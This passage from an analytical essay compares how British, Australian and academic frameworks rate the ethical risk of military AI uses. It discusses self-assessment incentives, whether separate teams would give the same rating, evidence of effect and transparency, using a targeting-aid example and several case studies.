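The matrix is the closest thing to a rating, but the team uses it to estimate "the risk to the project objectives" if it leaves an issue alone. In the worked example, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm, the risk is "High", and the expected outcome is a lower risk to the project, for instance through more support from stakeholders. That row does not include harm to the people the algorithm treats unfairly. A team that applied the matrix literally could give a low rating to a serious wrong that nobody was likely to discover.

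Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid that is meant to recognise protected people and places, had "improved ethical decision making" as one of its main performance measures from the start, so failing to notice a surrendering soldier also meant failing to meet an objective. The case study *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team worked. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios with difficult decisions. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then discussed how software could support the law and the rules of engagement. Their discussions led to a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also put the risks it found into a matrix and checked at each milestone whether it had reduced them, designed them out or still had to watch them.

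This is more thorough than a form that someone fills in once. But the case study does not report the individual ratings, and its authors had an interest in a good result. One worked for Athena AI, and two had helped to write the method. The case study mentions that the project's reputation for ethics brought the company more business, which gives firms a reason to take ethics seriously but also to describe their efforts favourably.

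In a second application of the method, *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) were more critical of it. They examined an imagined command system based on a research prototype that one operator had used to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 exercise. They went through all 20 topics and used parts of the checklist, but not the matrix. The work took one full-time person about three months.

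They found three gaps that went well beyond this system. Defence needed clearer rules on who answers for decisions made by or with AI, better training for operators and commanders, and a policy on collecting and using data. They also noticed a subtler problem with having operators control the vehicles by choosing from preset "plays", such as searching an area. If an operator can see a better option that isn't on the menu, it is unclear whether the operator should answer for the result.

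Gaetjens and colleagues proposed adding a rating for each topic, from 1 (little or no risk) to 3 (must be dealt with before deployment), so that teams could spend their time on the important ones. They also asked for definitions of terms such as "ethical risk", which the method lacked. Without definitions, two teams using the same matrix could be rating different things.

### Sorting by purpose

Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, avoid scores by sorting uses into three groups:

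- **Sustainment and support** includes office work, logistics and the security of a force's own networks.
- **Adversarial and non-kinetic** uses range from countering cyber attacks to carrying them out.
- **Adversarial and kinetic** uses range from software that helps to identify targets to autonomous weapons.

Ethical difficulty rises from the first group to the third, and use cases in each group must also meet the requirements of the groups before it. For example, a cyber weapon must be transparent, as a support tool must, and must also avoid escalation. Taddeo and colleagues sort by purpose because people can easily repurpose software, which makes its original function a poor guide to what it will do.

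The scheme is quick to apply, and a supplier cannot lower the category by promising better safeguards. But the lowest group is too broad. Under "support", Taddeo and colleagues discuss one of the most critical uses, an AI system that would help a government decide within minutes whether a missile launch is a threat. They recognise that support uses can raise serious problems, including surveillance of a force's own staff, so the fault is mainly in treating the order of the groups as a ranking, rather than in their analysis. Their five principles also cover only the first two groups. They left kinetic uses, where guidance matters most, for a later stage of their research.

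Governments also use fixed categories. The EU's AI Act sorts civilian systems by risk and bans some practices, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would apply if a police force used the same recognition software. European armed forces can at most use the Act as a model for their own rules.

The United States categorised national security uses of AI in an October 2024 framework that accompanied a memorandum by President Biden. The framework prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights. It also forbade agencies to use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system was rigorously tested and overseen by trained people. For nuclear weapons, it required a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which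 is broader than requiring human control of the launch alone. A second list covered high-impact uses, which were allowed only with extra safeguards such as a risk assessment.

These lists depend on who is president. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, under which the memorandum had been written, and ordered a review of the policies that followed. The revocation did not itself cancel the lists, but it left their future in doubt, and it is unclear how far agencies still apply them. The Pentagon's 2026 demand for "any lawful use" suggests a move away from such restrictions.

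### One recognition aid, three results

The differences are easier to see with one system. Suppose software marks suspected launchers in drone images, and an officer checks each one with a second sensor before deciding whether to strike. Of the 200 strikes the software proposes each year, 5% are wrong.

Without the officer's check, the force would carry out 10 wrongful strikes a year. If the team assumes the check catches 90% of the mistakes, it rates the use under **JSP 936** on the one strike that remains. The published part of the directive does not explain how to combine severity and likelihood, so one team might call this risk major and another severe. If the check actually catches only half the mistakes, the force will carry out five wrongful strikes a year, but the rating will stay the same until someone notices.

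**The Australian matrix.** The team would produce something like this, with columns for dates and names:

| Issue | Risk to the project | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses construction vehicles with launchers | High | Add training images and retest | Half complete |
| Performance in snow unknown | Medium | Test in winter | Not started |
| Officers may trust the display too much | High | Put errors into exercises | Complete |

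The result is a list of tasks with no overall rating. It shows the team what to do next, which the British rating does not. But the team can complete every row without anyone deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under Taddeo's categories, software that helps to identify targets belongs to the most problematic group because it is kinetic, regardless of how many mistakes it makes.

| What changes | JSP 936 | Australian matrix | Taddeo's categories |
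|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's check improves | The rating may fall | The team updates a row | No change |
| The check works worse than expected | No change until someone reassesses the use | No change until the next review | No change, but the use is already in the top group |
| The force uses the software only to count its own vehicles | A new and probably much lower rating | New rows | The use moves to support |

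The results differ because the British team rates a use together with its controls, the Australian team rates unfinished work, and Taddeo and colleagues look only at purpose. A force could reasonably combine the three approaches. The purpose of a use would set a minimum level of approval that no safeguard could lower, a list of questions would help the team find the harms, and a rating of the risk that remains after controls would help the approver decide whether to go ahead. Missile warning would need its own high minimum, because its purpose would otherwise class it as support.

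### Who does the rating

In Britain, the people who want a project to go ahead are the first to rate it. *Principles into Practice*, another of the training cards, describes self-assessment as the first step in identifying ethical risk, and mentions an independent ethics panel only as a possibility for certain kinds of system. A higher rating means more experts, more senior approvers and probably more delay, so even an honest team may prefer the lower of two plausible ratings.

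The first score also determines whether experts get involved, so a score that is too low may go uncorrected. Suppose 20 of 100 projects deserve at least a medium score, and the teams underrate five of them. No specialist is then required to look at those five or at the 80 low-risk projects. If experts rechecked a random fifth of these 85 projects, they would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. The check would take little work and give teams a reason to score carefully.

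Teams are most likely to underrate tools that influence a strike indirectly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), one point raised at a December 2025 meeting was that decision-support tools used before the targeting stage can have an "invisible" but significant influence on later decisions. One suggestion was to track where different AI systems had informed many smaller actions, and how people had checked them. Such a record would help expose chains of events like the one that led from the faulty camera to the strike.

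Suppliers can also rate their own products. *Statement of AI Ethics Assurance* (Kennedy-Long, 2026) gives the developer's rating of NOVA, a military training platform, as "moderate" residual risk under JSP 936. This does not show that the ministry agrees. Still, the developer did not choose "minor", even though it had an incentive to make the product look safe and the FCAS engineers had called training software relatively uncritical.

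American guidance has a similar weakness. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, examined a 2022 Pentagon plan for responsible AI and a set of worksheets from its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology. They concluded that both leave hard ethical judgements to local staff who may lack the expertise. One worksheet asks whether the team has identified everyone with a stake in the system, but the guidance gives no criteria for who counts, so a team could answer yes without considering the people who live near the target.

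The British Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how its organisations are applying the policy, defends local rating as a way to balance fast development with safeguards. The organisations manage risks at the lowest appropriate level, though novel, contentious or higher-risk uses may still need a very senior decision. Local rating also makes sense because a project team usually knows its system best. But it depends on having enough experts to support the teams, and the report identifies the shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge across all the organisations.

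Urgent purchases put the process under more strain. The Ministry of Defence consulted its panel in May 2024 about how to handle AI that forces need quickly, and the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record a warning that less time for testing makes it harder to know how predictable a system is. One suggestion was to compensate by explaining the system's outputs better. That would help an officer notice some mistakes, but it would not show how the system behaves in snow if nobody has tested it there. The training cards contain a firmer warning about haste: "Doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage."

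### Would two teams give the same rating?

No defence organisation appears to have published a test of whether independent teams rate the same use case alike. Blanchard and colleagues criticised the Australian method for not specifying how to ensure repeatable results. The public parts of the British process do not specify this either, and the advisory panel heard in 2024 that identifying the risk thresholds was still "an ongoing process".

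A simple percentage of agreement would not show whether two teams identify the same dangerous uses, which is what matters. Suppose each team rates the same 100 uses and gives 20 of them a high rating. They agree on 70 of the 100, but 65 of those are uses that neither team rated high. Only five uses are on both high-risk lists, and the expected overlap would be four if each team had picked its 20 at random.

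Disagreement between teams can be useful. The panel warned against turning ethical assessment into a tick-box exercise, because risks differ with each operational context and teams have to weigh competing considerations. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a trade-off between detailed guidance, which fits one case well, and general guidance, which supports repeatable decisions across many. Two teams that disagree about a hard case may each have noticed something important, which is a good reason to have them compare their reasoning. But the level of approval should not depend on which team filled in the form.

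### Have ratings stopped or changed a project?

Some evidence suggests that discussing ethics changes what teams do. In Britain, three real project teams took part in ethics workshops and found them a valuable prompt, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). Existing procedures already covered some ethical principles well, but others needed specific attention. The workshops led to a recommendation for more guidance, and the ministry later produced its toolkit. Roberson and colleagues mention that the Athena AI team added to the software's training to reduce ethical risk.

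There is much less evidence about ratings. *Laying the Groundwork* appeared about a year after JSP 936, and the Ministry of Defence called its progress "formative". The report does not give the number of uses at each rating or name any project that the ministry stopped or redesigned because of its rating. It does mention that the policy has allowed teams to go ahead "with greater confidence", but that confidence is desirable only if the assessments are right.

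Projects may go unstopped because teams that expect a critical rating drop an idea or add safeguards before they write anything down, in which case the process would be working as well as it could. The ministry could also say that stopping projects is not the aim. Teams using the toolkit consider the harm of not using AI, and a rating that helped a useful medical drone reach the battlefield sooner would be a success. Both explanations are reasonable, but the ministry could give them even if the ratings had no effect. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which software developers and students gave similar answers to questions about ethical decisions whether or not they had read a code of ethics.

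The ministry could learn more about its rating process without revealing secrets. It could publish how many projects entered the process at each rating, how many left with a different rating, and how many ended there. It could also submit a fictitious project with a serious flaw, such as a targeting aid whose only safeguard is an officer with three seconds to decide. If the project was approved as "moderate", the ministry would learn, before anyone was hurt, that the process can miss a serious flaw.

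### What outsiders can see

Britain has become more open about its policy than about its results. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) reported that the ministry refused to publish the advisory panel's minutes, although independent members had repeatedly asked for openness. The campaign group obtained papers under freedom of information law and released them itself. The ministry has since published minutes routinely, along with the first part of JSP 936, but the toolkit, the library of cases and the ratings are still not public.

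The panel only partly substitutes for public scrutiny. According to the Ministry of Defence's web page for the panel, it gives advice and has no power to make decisions. It has reviewed draft policies and some real cases, but there is no sign that it regularly checks ratings. In December 2025 it met for the first time since February, and members asked to meet more often. Officials told the meeting that they were planning to update the policy in response to newer AI and a more dangerous world.

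The strongest argument for secrecy is that a detailed risk assessment lists a weapon's weaknesses. An enemy who read that recognition software failed on vehicles under coloured tarpaulins would cover its vehicles with them. This argument is convincing for individual assessments, but it doesn't apply to a yearly count of ratings or to the blank form, most of whose opening questions could also be used in a hospital. The ministry could also still show full assessments to a few people outside the project who have security clearance and the power to change a rating.
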